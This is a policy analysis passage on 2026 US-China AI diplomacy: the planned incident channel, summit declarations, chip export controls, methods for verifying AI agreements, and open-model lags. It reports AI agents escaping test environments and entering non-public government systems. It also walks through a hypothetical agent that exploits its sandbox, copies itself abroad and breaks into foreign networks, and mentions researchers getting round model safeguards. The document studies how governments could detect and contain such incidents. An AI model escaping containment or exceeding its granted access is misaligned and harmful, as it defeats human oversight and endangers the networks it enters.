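Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September 2026 to prepare for Xi's state visit. The talks covered trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). China's commerce ministry said this was the two countries' first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Diplomats and White House security staff had handled the Geneva talks.

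Moving AI into the trade talks has the advantage of an established routine, since those talks were already in their eighth round. But officials who bargain over tariffs may come to treat AI safety as one more item to trade. A breakdown over tariffs could also stop the AI talks.

Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results late on the evening of the 25th, and China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

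| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the talks | "established" | agreed to establish |
| Purpose | exchange views on risks and benefits | exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | agreed to establish, for "SI incidents" | agreed to establish, for "AI incidents" |

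The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the two governments probably have the same systems in mind. But an official who wanted to avoid sending a warning could read the term in its older sense, AI far beyond human ability, and argue that the model in question did not qualify.

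The US and Chinese governments agreed to establish an AI safety channel, which does not mean that one already exists. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit brought no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that the agreement followed weeks of calls from prominent people in technology and politics for stricter regulation. Trump and Xi differed openly about the danger. Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi wanted the technology to develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Trump was also reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American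 lead.

### What Bessent described

Bessent gave the fullest official description of the arrangement on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting the dialogue to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected officials to compare their methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. The direct channel would let either government promptly warn the other about a serious incident. He also said the two countries had to reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", a phrase that echoes Bull's idea of great-power responsibility.

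Bessent's list came from the American side, and China's public summary named none of these areas of work, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, criticised its own government, arguing that China had set out no clear agenda for the dialogue and had left the Americans to shape most of it.

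Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. Berkowitz adds that they have not explained what kinds of notice they would give, whereas the 1988 agreement on missile tests specified what each notice had to contain. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one government could mistake a technical accident for an attack.

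The 1963 hotline memorandum was nearly as vague as this arrangement and let the leaders judge when an emergency had begun. That worked because the leaders usually knew as much about a crisis as anyone did. But an AI incident would probably start inside a company, and someone far below the president would have to recognise it first.

Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that give away nothing sensitive. He too thought distrust between the governments could slow this down.

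### Shenzhen, 19 November 2026

Trump began his speech at the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit (APEC) in Shenzhen, China, with AI. "It's almost completely good, but it's got some bad elements," he told the other leaders, and said these needed careful management. He then opposed regulation that would control or stifle the technology and promised not to allow it.

Reports of Trump's APEC speech differ over one important word. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on notes by reporters travelling with the president, quotes him as opposing "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Agency's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) has "globalist" instead of "robust". The words sound similar, and "globalist" is more likely in a speech to foreign leaders. Opposing only "globalist" regulation would also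 leave him free to regulate at home. In either version, he rejected binding international rules.

Xi's speech to the same meeting was mostly about growth. He described the digital economy and AI as engines of innovation and offered $20 million for APEC cooperation. By China's account, he was more direct with Trump in private, asking that the two countries coordinate to prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese account names no safety mechanism. The leaders did agree to draw up an action plan for what Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) calls a "relationship of strategic stability".

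Bessent went further the next day, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is also weaker. A person can be involved in a decision by approving a computer's recommendation in a few seconds, which is not what most people mean by control. The only source for the agreement so far is Bessent's statement.

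It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a date. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so Washington may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. If officials met separately, they have produced no public result more definite than the one Bessent described.

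### Three presidents and a declaration

Later that day Xi chaired a meeting with Trump and President Vladimir Putin of Russia, the first among the three countries' heads of state. Xinhua's *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that "major countries shoulder special responsibilities". He called good relations among them a must. Trump said that the three, as nuclear powers, had "a special and important responsibility" for world peace and stability. Putin spoke of shared responsibilities under the UN Charter and offered to strengthen cooperation on AI governance. In Xinhua's account, only Putin mentioned AI at the meeting.

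The three presidents then issued a short statement, the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026). They would reform the United Nations so that it responds better to global challenges, increase supplies of refined fuel, and resist what they regard as abuse of jurisdiction by the International Criminal Court. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. None of its four points mentions AI, and the statement does not use the phrase "special responsibilities".

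The leaders thus claimed a special role in speech but left it out of the text they signed, much as Bull had advised great powers to do. The text does refer to them as permanent members of the Security Council, the one place where their rank is formal. Trump based the responsibility on nuclear weapons, which puts Russia in the group. Basing it on building the most capable AI systems would include the United States and China but leave Russia out.

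Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, call the declaration symbolic, with no arms-control commitments and no time frame for the nuclear dialogue. China's agreement to any dialogue is still a small change, because it has long resisted formal nuclear talks on the grounds that its arsenal is much smaller.

### Chips

A few days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips and servers (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*, 2026). A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips can still rent time on them in a data centre abroad, and the new limits target this route. The leaders were friendly in Shenzhen but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls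 unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

Experts disagree about how U.S. chip export controls affect AI safety talks with China, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. The American company Anthropic had argued in a policy memo for both tighter controls and deeper safety talks. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, replied that a strategy that publicly attributes Chinese progress to theft and loopholes would make technical talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact.

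The record so far supports neither side fully. China complained about chip restrictions at Geneva, and the talks failed. It had the same complaint in the autumn of 2026, yet Xi still asked for coordination, though of a kind that would require very little of China. It is harder to say whether Beijing would open its laboratories to inspectors while Washington restricts its access to chips. Mallaby's bargain aims to win that kind of concession, but it is risky because the United States would hand over hardware at once in return for promises it could not easily check.

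### An escaped model

A hypothetical incident shows how much the two governments have left unsettled, and real events have already come close to how it begins. Tsinghua CISS cites reports that an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out computer tasks by itself, escaped during testing into an environment run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI also disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise in June 2026. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

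Suppose an American company is testing a more capable agent late on a Friday night in California, which is Saturday afternoon in Beijing. The agent finds a flaw in its test environment and copies itself to rented servers in Malaysia. From there it breaks into the networks of two Chinese universities and a port operator, looking for more computing power.

The company's engineers notice after two hours. The channel links governments, and neither has said whether companies must report to it, or how fast. A 2025 California law gave large developers up to 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to state officials rather than federal ones.

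No public text names the office that would answer if the engineers called Washington anyway. Bessent's Treasury Department negotiated the arrangement, but it does not run the country's cyber defences. The office would also need someone on duty at the weekend, whereas the Cold War hotline had military staff on duty at all hours.

The duty officer, if there is one, must then decide whether this is a serious incident. The agent has entered three networks and broken nothing. A warning now would be early enough to help, but it would embarrass the company and perhaps the president, and it might prove unnecessary. Because the governments have published no threshold for a serious incident, the officer is tempted to wait, as both superpowers did when their early-warning systems gave false alarms in 1979 and 1983.

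If Washington does send a warning, it has to decide what to include. Chinese defenders would need the addresses of the Malaysian servers, the software flaws the agent is using and some way to recognise its traffic. The same details would show Beijing how well an American model can hack, and might expose flaws that American intelligence wants to keep for itself. No public text specifies what a warning must include or limits how the receiver may use it.

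Neither government has promised to confirm receipt of a message, reply to it, or hold off from retaliation while the other investigates. By Saturday evening, Chinese security officers may have traced the intrusion to an account in an American company's name. Their superiors will then have to decide whether to believe a warning that the intrusion was an accident or evidence that looks like espionage, which is the confusion LaRoche fears.

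Somebody also has to stop the agent, and the quickest way is for the Malaysian hosting company to switch off the servers. No public text specifies who would tell the Malaysian government, or whether China or the United States could disable servers in Malaysia without asking.

Beijing might also have to warn Washington. If the universities notice the intruder before the company does, Beijing will want to ask whether it is American. Bessent described a channel through which a government reports a serious incident. Neither his description nor the published texts include a right to ask a question and get an answer, even though in this case Washington, which has the duty to warn, would not yet know that anything had happened.

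The last step is a review of what went wrong. The US and Soviet navies reviewed their incidents every year and changed some of their habits as a result. The new dialogue could do the same for AI, but neither government has given it that task. Of all the steps from the engineers' discovery to the review, the published commitments cover only the existence of a line for sending the warning.

### Would Beijing answer?

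China has a poor record of answering in a crisis. On 1 April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island, where China held them for 11 days. A direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but American officials spent hours trying to reach anyone in Beijing who could speak with authority. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. China refused, saying the shooting had not created the right atmosphere for talks.

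These refusals had different causes. In 2001 lower-level officials probably had no permission to speak until the leadership had agreed on a position. In 2023 the refusal was a form of protest. Chinese officers have also long suspected that safety arrangements make it easier for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China's coast. An AI channel could run into the first two problems, since a duty officer in Beijing may have no authority to act on a warning, and the leadership may stop using the line in protest over something else, such as Taiwan.

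Still, an AI warning could fare better than these two cases suggest. In both, the Americans wanted a conversation, and China saw itself as the injured party. An AI warning could work more like the notices sent through the nuclear risk reduction centres, where the sender delivers facts and needs no discussion. China has sent such notices when it chose to, as when it told Washington before firing a long-range missile into the Pacific in September 2024. A planned test is easier to announce than a failure, however, and the channel will depend on each government's willingness to report its own accidents.

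### A concert of three?

Stacie Goddard, a political scientist at Wellesley College, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that Trump had replaced great-power competition with great-power collusion. In her account, Trump wants the leaders of the strongest states to manage the world together and let one another act freely in their own regions. She compared this to the Concert of Europe and doubted that it would bring lasting stability. The label caught on, and in September 2026 Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, titled a post "So How Is The Concert of Trump Going?"

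Contact between the great powers is rather frequent by the standards of the Concert of Europe. Trump and Xi planned four meetings in 2026, whereas the Concert's founders held four congresses in their first seven years. Some of Xi's advice in Shenzhen also resembles the Concert's rules as Elrod lists them. He wanted the three countries to tell one another in advance about sensitive matters, act with caution, respect one another's red lines and set up crisis communication mechanisms. The Shenzhen declaration is thin, but so was Article VI of the Quadruple Alliance, and the habit of meeting mattered more than the text.

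But a concert also settles disputes jointly, and the three leaders have done little of this. They discussed Ukraine, the Middle East and the Korean Peninsula, but their declaration named no current war. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) complains that it does not even set out spheres of influence on the model of Yalta, which would at least be tangible. Most of what the three did agree on protects themselves. The International Criminal Court has had a warrant out for Putin since 2023, and the proposed reform of the United Nations would come from governments that hold a veto there. This fits Goddard's idea of collusion better than the idea of a concert that maintains order in general.

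Neither "collusion" nor "concert" describes great power relations on AI very well. Washington tightened its chip limits in the same week that it praised its friendship with Beijing, and there is no public sign that it consulted Beijing first. Colluding governments would have divided the field or held back together. Humphreys thought a concert possible when great powers fear disorder enough to prefer acting together, but Trump, who finds AI "almost completely good", does not fear disorder from it that much. Jervis thought a concert needed a third member, and Russia does not fill that role because on AI it could offer little help to a country that suffered for cooperating.

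The dealings of 2023 to 2026 come closest to a narrower function on Bull's list, the control of crises between rivals, and even that is at an early stage. In 1963 the superpowers had a working teletype link about ten weeks after signing a memorandum. Ten weeks after the Washington summit, neither government had announced that the AI channel was in service. Trump and Xi have confirmed that they will meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on a threshold, a duty officer and a time limit for replies without either making concessions on chips.

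## What great powers could detect and stop

A warning channel needs no inspectors, because each government uses it to report on itself. A promise to limit AI is harder to rely on. If Washington agreed to hold back its laboratories, it would want to know that Beijing was holding back too, and each government would need enough control over its own companies to keep the promise. Since 2025 researchers have written a good deal about verification, the use of agreed methods to check that a state is keeping a commitment. How well verification would work depends on which of the four dangers the promise concerns.

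### The four dangers compared

No government has agreed what would count as a breach, so the entries in this table are judgements based on current proposals and technical work.

| Danger | States that must take part | What would be a breach | Could a rival see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by criminals or states | Every state where a developer could publish a highly capable model | Releasing a model without agreed safeguards, or attacking with one | A release, yes; secret use by a state, rarely |
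| Loss of control | Every state with enough chips to train leading models, now mainly the United States and China | Training above an agreed limit, doing banned research or hiding an escaped model | Large data centres, yes; small ones and research, mostly no |
| Military accident or escalation | Any two rivals whose forces meet | Letting software take a decision reserved for people | Hardly ever before something goes wrong |
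| A race that erodes caution | The United States and China | Training or releasing a model before finishing agreed tests | A release, yes; a skipped test, only with inspectors inside |

An agreement to prevent criminal misuse requires the widest membership, because a criminal needs only one unguarded model. Even if every American company protects its systems, criminals could download an equally capable model that a company elsewhere publishes without safeguards. A rival power can detect a public release and test the model itself, but it is much less likely to detect an intelligence service using a model in secret. No great power is likely to promise to stop spying, either.

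The number of states needed to contain the risk of losing control of AI depends on how many have enough chips to train a leading model. Few do, so for now the United States and China could manage most of that risk between them. They could define a breach as a training run above a certain number of calculations, which is much more precise than a ban on dangerous research.

Two rivals can reduce the risk of military accidents on their own, as the American and Soviet navies did. But a missile battery under human control looks the same from a satellite as one run by software. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) contrasts this with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which inspectors could tell missile types apart by measuring neutrons. No instrument can show in advance that an AI system will behave harmfully, and attempts to read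 a model's inner workings do not yet give proof that experts would generally accept.

The race is mainly between the United States and China, so it is clear who would need to join an agreement. Keeping one is harder because each side reacts to what it thinks the other is doing. If China cannot tell whether an American company has finished its tests, it may speed up even if nobody has cheated.

### Finding the chips

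Most proposals for limiting AI training start with chips because they are physical objects that leave traces. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure known chips are not used for anything forbidden. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to require less computing power. New chips are easier to track because only a handful of companies make them, though several are outside the great powers.

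The research group Epoch AI has counted 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. It has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but has located only about 15 per cent of the total in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work would trace many of the rest and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough and very high upper bound on the size of a secret cluster.

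Satellites can help find large data centres. A site with 10,000 H100 chips, the Nvidia model that researchers use as a yardstick, draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling towers look odd on such a small building. In one test, an automated classifier found every data centre in its sample above that power and none below it. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles a hospital's, and a 100-chip facility fits in a 12-metre container. These estimates rest on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But the estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide a site, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a deliberately concealed one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

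These sizes matter for where a treaty sets its limit. An H100 performs about 10^15 calculations a second at a precision common in training, and suppose that a cluster achieves 40 per cent of that. A training run of F calculations on N chips then takes

t = F / (N × 4 × 10^14) seconds

Satellites would probably miss a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips. In about 29 days, that cluster could perform 10^24 calculations, the limit for a training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Other proposals ban only training runs above 10^27 calculations, which would take the same cluster about 80 years and a cluster of 10,000 chips about eight. The higher limit is therefore much easier to check, but it permits runs a thousand times larger than Scher and colleagues consider safe.

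### Inspecting the chips

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) assesses ten checks that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its chip export rules. In data centre visits, inspectors compare the serial numbers on a sample of chips with the records. These visits are well established and work well, but they are expensive and intrusive. Paper checks alone are weak because smugglers can forge documents.

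Inspectors who visit a site can also be fooled. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the conspirators filled a site with non-working replica servers carrying the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the machines actually run. They rate video inspection as less reliable than a visit, partly because AI can now generate a convincing live feed of a room that does not exist.

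A cheaper method is to ask the owner of a particular chip to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which would be hard if the chip were really in another country. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about nine a year for every 2,000 in one study, so removing a few more would not disrupt them much.

A chip's location can also be checked by how quickly it replies to a message. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, and a trusted server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no farther away than

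d = c × t / 2

where c is about 300,000 kilometres a second and t is the time for the round trip. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. One in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, could not answer a Singapore server in less than 17 milliseconds. A smuggler can slow the reply but cannot beat this limit, provided nobody has copied the key or broken into the server. Ordinary internet traffic is much slower than light, however. If the checker relies on typical internet delays to estimate distance, a fast private line can make a distant chip look close. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost of the server network at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Nvidia is developing a version, but the method cannot see chips in a warehouse or on a ship.

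These measures were all designed to let a seller check its customers. The United States can make such checks a condition of sale, but it cannot do so for chips that China makes itself. Rivals would have to check each other, so American companies would have to admit Chinese or international inspectors to their data centres.

A chip's location does not show what it is computing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones treaties need most are the least mature. Software that analyses power use and network traffic can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have tested it only on owners who were not trying to fool it. A tamper-resistant meter inside the chip would provide better evidence. Ansari cites an estimate that such a meter would take 18 months to four years to develop and another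 four years to become widespread. If companies began now, it would be widespread some time between 2032 and the end of 2034.

Governments might be able to verify AI agreements without waiting for new chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests attaching devices to existing chips, either to record the data they exchange or to measure their power use. Both sides would vet the devices. A separate trusted computer would then repeat parts of the declared work and compare the results, so inspectors would not need to see the model. The idea is attractive because the need for secrecy is one of the main objections to inspection, but nobody has yet built and tested a complete system.

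### People who would know

Great powers could learn little about AI research by tracking chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study that found researchers had developed about half of the new techniques behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the computing power of fewer than eight H100 chips. Nobody has a way to find every cluster of that size. Some ideas work only at large scale, so a secret project would eventually need more chips, but by then it might have made a lot of progress.

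The people involved are easier to identify. Scher estimates that tens of thousands worldwide have the skills to advance the most capable systems. A treaty could protect and pay whistleblowers among them, as the US securities regulator does when it gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. Inspectors could also interview researchers. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand an inspection anywhere at short notice. The right may still deter violations, but this is hard to judge because no member has ever used it.

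Baker and his co-authors describe three verification methods that depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence) and three that depend on devices in or around the chips. They expect the methods that depend on people to give some assurance with little preparation, but expect the devices to remain open to evasion until engineers have done substantial further work.

Several imperfect methods can be strong together. If each of the six had a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, at least one would succeed 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.6^6 ≈ 0.95). The three human methods alone would succeed 78 per cent of the time. These figures are invented, and independence is a generous assumption, because a government that frightens its scientists into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews. Companies are also automating research, which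 may leave fewer people on a project who could report it.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) is more optimistic. It says many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed this very soon, given strong political will and some cooperation from the countries being checked. This is plausible for large training runs in declared data centres, which an agreement signed this winter could monitor with satellites, visits, informants and spies. Such an agreement could not give much confidence about small hidden clusters or research.

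### Governments and their companies

A government could breach an agreement without knowing it, because companies build the systems and one could exceed an agreed limit without telling the state. Scher suggests placing full-time auditors inside the companies most able to break the rules, as the US nuclear regulator has done at power plants since 1978. The hardest part may be how Washington and Beijing would check each other's policing of their own firms, which Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine.

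The United States showed in June 2026 how quickly it can act against a company. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly told officials that researchers had found a way round the models' safeguards to reach their hacking abilities. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users at short notice, and switched off both models for everyone.

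Anthropic also disputed the danger. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* records that the company called the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models. Two weeks later the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again. It then lifted the controls on both models, and on 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the outcome as a fragile truce. An American company and its own government could not agree on whether the models were dangerous, which suggests how hard it would be for two rival governments to agree on whether a breach had occurred.

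The legal basis was also uncertain. The department treated online use of a model as an export, although it had said in three earlier opinions that remote use of software was not one. A customer with staff in Canada sued. Export law concerns foreign access, so it offers no obvious way to stop an American company from training a model or selling it to Americans. Washington would probably need a different law to promise Beijing a limit on training.

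NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out that Trump's executive order of June 2026 disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". Companies have accepted limits anyway. DW reports that the government asked OpenAI to restrict its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" for such models in August but did not publish it.

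The power to impose export controls by private letter helps in an emergency. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the Anthropic order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). But a treaty partner would see this informality as a drawback, because a department that can impose a control this way can also lift it this way, and Beijing cannot check whether Washington is applying rules it has never published.

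China has wider powers over its firms and has used them more often. In April 2026 its planning agency issued a one-line ruling that blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI start-up that had moved from Beijing to Singapore (Associated Press, *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*, 2026). Beijing also barred the two founders from leaving the country, according to a Financial Times report cited by Fortune (2026). In July officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the best Chinese models (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, 2026).

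In October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use Chinese models online, but companies would face controls on transferring the underlying technology abroad. Days later, a social media account linked to state television said that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed a registration process for publishing their models openly. The American order had done roughly the reverse by restricting online use. The Chinese approach covers the step that matters more for containment, because a company can shut down an online service but cannot recall a published model.

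Both governments have therefore shown that they can control a leading AI company. So far they have mostly used that power to keep technology from foreigners, and neither has used it to fulfill a promise to the other.

### How long a lead lasts

A government can act on a dangerous capability only until someone releases an open-weight model that has it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about AI research, calculated in December 2026 that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months.

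Suppose an American company discovers that its newest public model can do something very dangerous. The company takes four weeks to confirm the finding, and Washington takes two more to decide to tell Beijing. The two governments then take six weeks to agree on a response, and companies take two to carry it out, for a total of 14 weeks. If open models lag by three months, or 13 weeks, one with the same capability might be released before the response is complete. If they lag by six and a half months, or about 28 weeks, the governments would have 14 weeks to spare.

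In practice, governments have usually been slower. The convention on reporting nuclear accidents took five months after Chernobyl, and the US-Soviet hotline took ten months after the Cuban missile crisis. Only the five-month response would fit within the longer lag, and neither would fit within the shorter one. To use a three-month window, the two governments would have to agree beforehand on whom to call and what each would ask its companies to do.

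The window also depends on when the danger is found. A company that finds it in testing before release has more time, because the published lags compare models that are already available. In the Anthropic case, officials learned of the problem when customers were already using the models, so part of the lag had already passed. Open models may also trail by less on a particular ability than they do on average across many tests.

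Only a few governments need to act in that window, at least for now. The best open models come from China, so the most urgent request would be for Beijing to hold back a Chinese company's next release, which the new registration process might let it do. Beijing would want to see the evidence, because it would be giving up one of its companies' main advantages abroad over a danger that an American company had found.

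The dispute over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is also relevant here. Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report in November. Reuters also quoted an unnamed American official as saying Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

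If the American official is right, Washington can lengthen the window by itself, because a company that withholds a dangerous model from the public also keeps it from competitors who would copy its answers. If the developers' account is right, withholding the model would slow them only a little, and Beijing's help would matter much more. The public evidence does not show which account is right. Either way, the accusation makes cooperation harder, because Washington would be asking for restraint from companies it has just accused of theft.

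### Research that rivals can share

Rivals can give each other some kinds of help without losing much. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) looks for research that rivals could share without strengthening each other. It warns that joint work could advance dangerous abilities everywhere, help the weaker side catch up, expose secrets, or let one side plant a hidden flaw in something the two have built together.

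Training models on human feedback fails this test because it makes them more useful as well as better behaved. People rate a model's answers, and developers train it to produce the kind they prefer. Tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon have a different problem, because a good test contains information that governments keep secret. Bucknall and colleagues find that verification methods and shared protocols may be the most suitable areas for cooperation.

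In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their verification methods. Great powers could work together in a similar way on a device that records a data centre's power use. Each side needs to trust the device, so each has a reason to help build it, and it makes nobody's AI more capable. It might still reveal how a data centre works, so engineers could first test it on a small cluster built for the purpose.

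Governments also need topics on which they already agree. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim et al., 2025) compares 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. It finds at least moderate overlap on every major risk except privacy, and strong overlap on making AI systems more transparent to their users. The collection dates from April 2024, however, and Trump has since revoked the Biden order that supplied much of the American material. Sandia National Laboratories propose unofficial talks between technical experts, including some from American weapons laboratories, which have experience checking compliance with treaties. In such talks, scientists can test an idea before either government has to defend it.

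Even safe research can be misused, since a government that learns to make its models more reliable may trust them with more weapons. Much of what makes an AI system safer also makes it more useful, which was not true of the coded locks that Ding studied. Reliable ways to detect an escaped model or switch it off are more like those locks in this respect.

### The barrel effect

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that a gap in one country's rules could endanger all countries. It calls this the "barrel effect", because a barrel holds water only up to its shortest stave. The group behind the report, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, wants a joint mechanism that could suspend hazardous research, restrict the flow of money and technology, and halt dangerous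 deployments.

The argument for including other countries is strongest for misuse, since criminals anywhere could use a single published model. It is also strong for loss of control, because an escaped system could spread beyond the country that built it. It hardly applies to military accidents, because China and the United States could make an accidental war between them less likely even if every other country refused to join.

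For now, few countries have enough chips to train a dangerous model, and the main ones are the United States and China. Weak rules in these countries matter more than weak rules elsewhere. Washington rejects binding international limits, and Chinese companies publish the strongest open models. The two governments would gain more from fixing these gaps than from pressing states without a large data centre to sign a treaty.

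That will change if training becomes cheaper. At the rate of improvement that Scher and his co-authors estimated, a model that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 120 in four. A facility that satellites can pick out today would shrink to fit in a couple of shipping containers, and many more countries, companies and perhaps criminal groups could afford one. Two governments might manage the danger at first, but by the fourth year they would need the help of nearly everyone else.

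## How smaller states respond to AI management by the great powers

Since 2023, governments outside the United States and China have used the United Nations, regional organisations and their own summits to ask for a share in decisions about AI. A few also host companies that are essential to making the most advanced chips.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

In September 2024 an advisory body appointed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres found that seven countries took part in all seven of the prominent non-UN AI initiatives it examined, while 118, mostly developing countries, took part in none. That month UN members agreed to create two bodies open to a wider membership, and in August 2025 the General Assembly set their terms without a vote. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve for three years and summarise the evidence without recommending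 policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and civil society groups. Both cover only non-military AI, so they cannot address the risk of accidental war.

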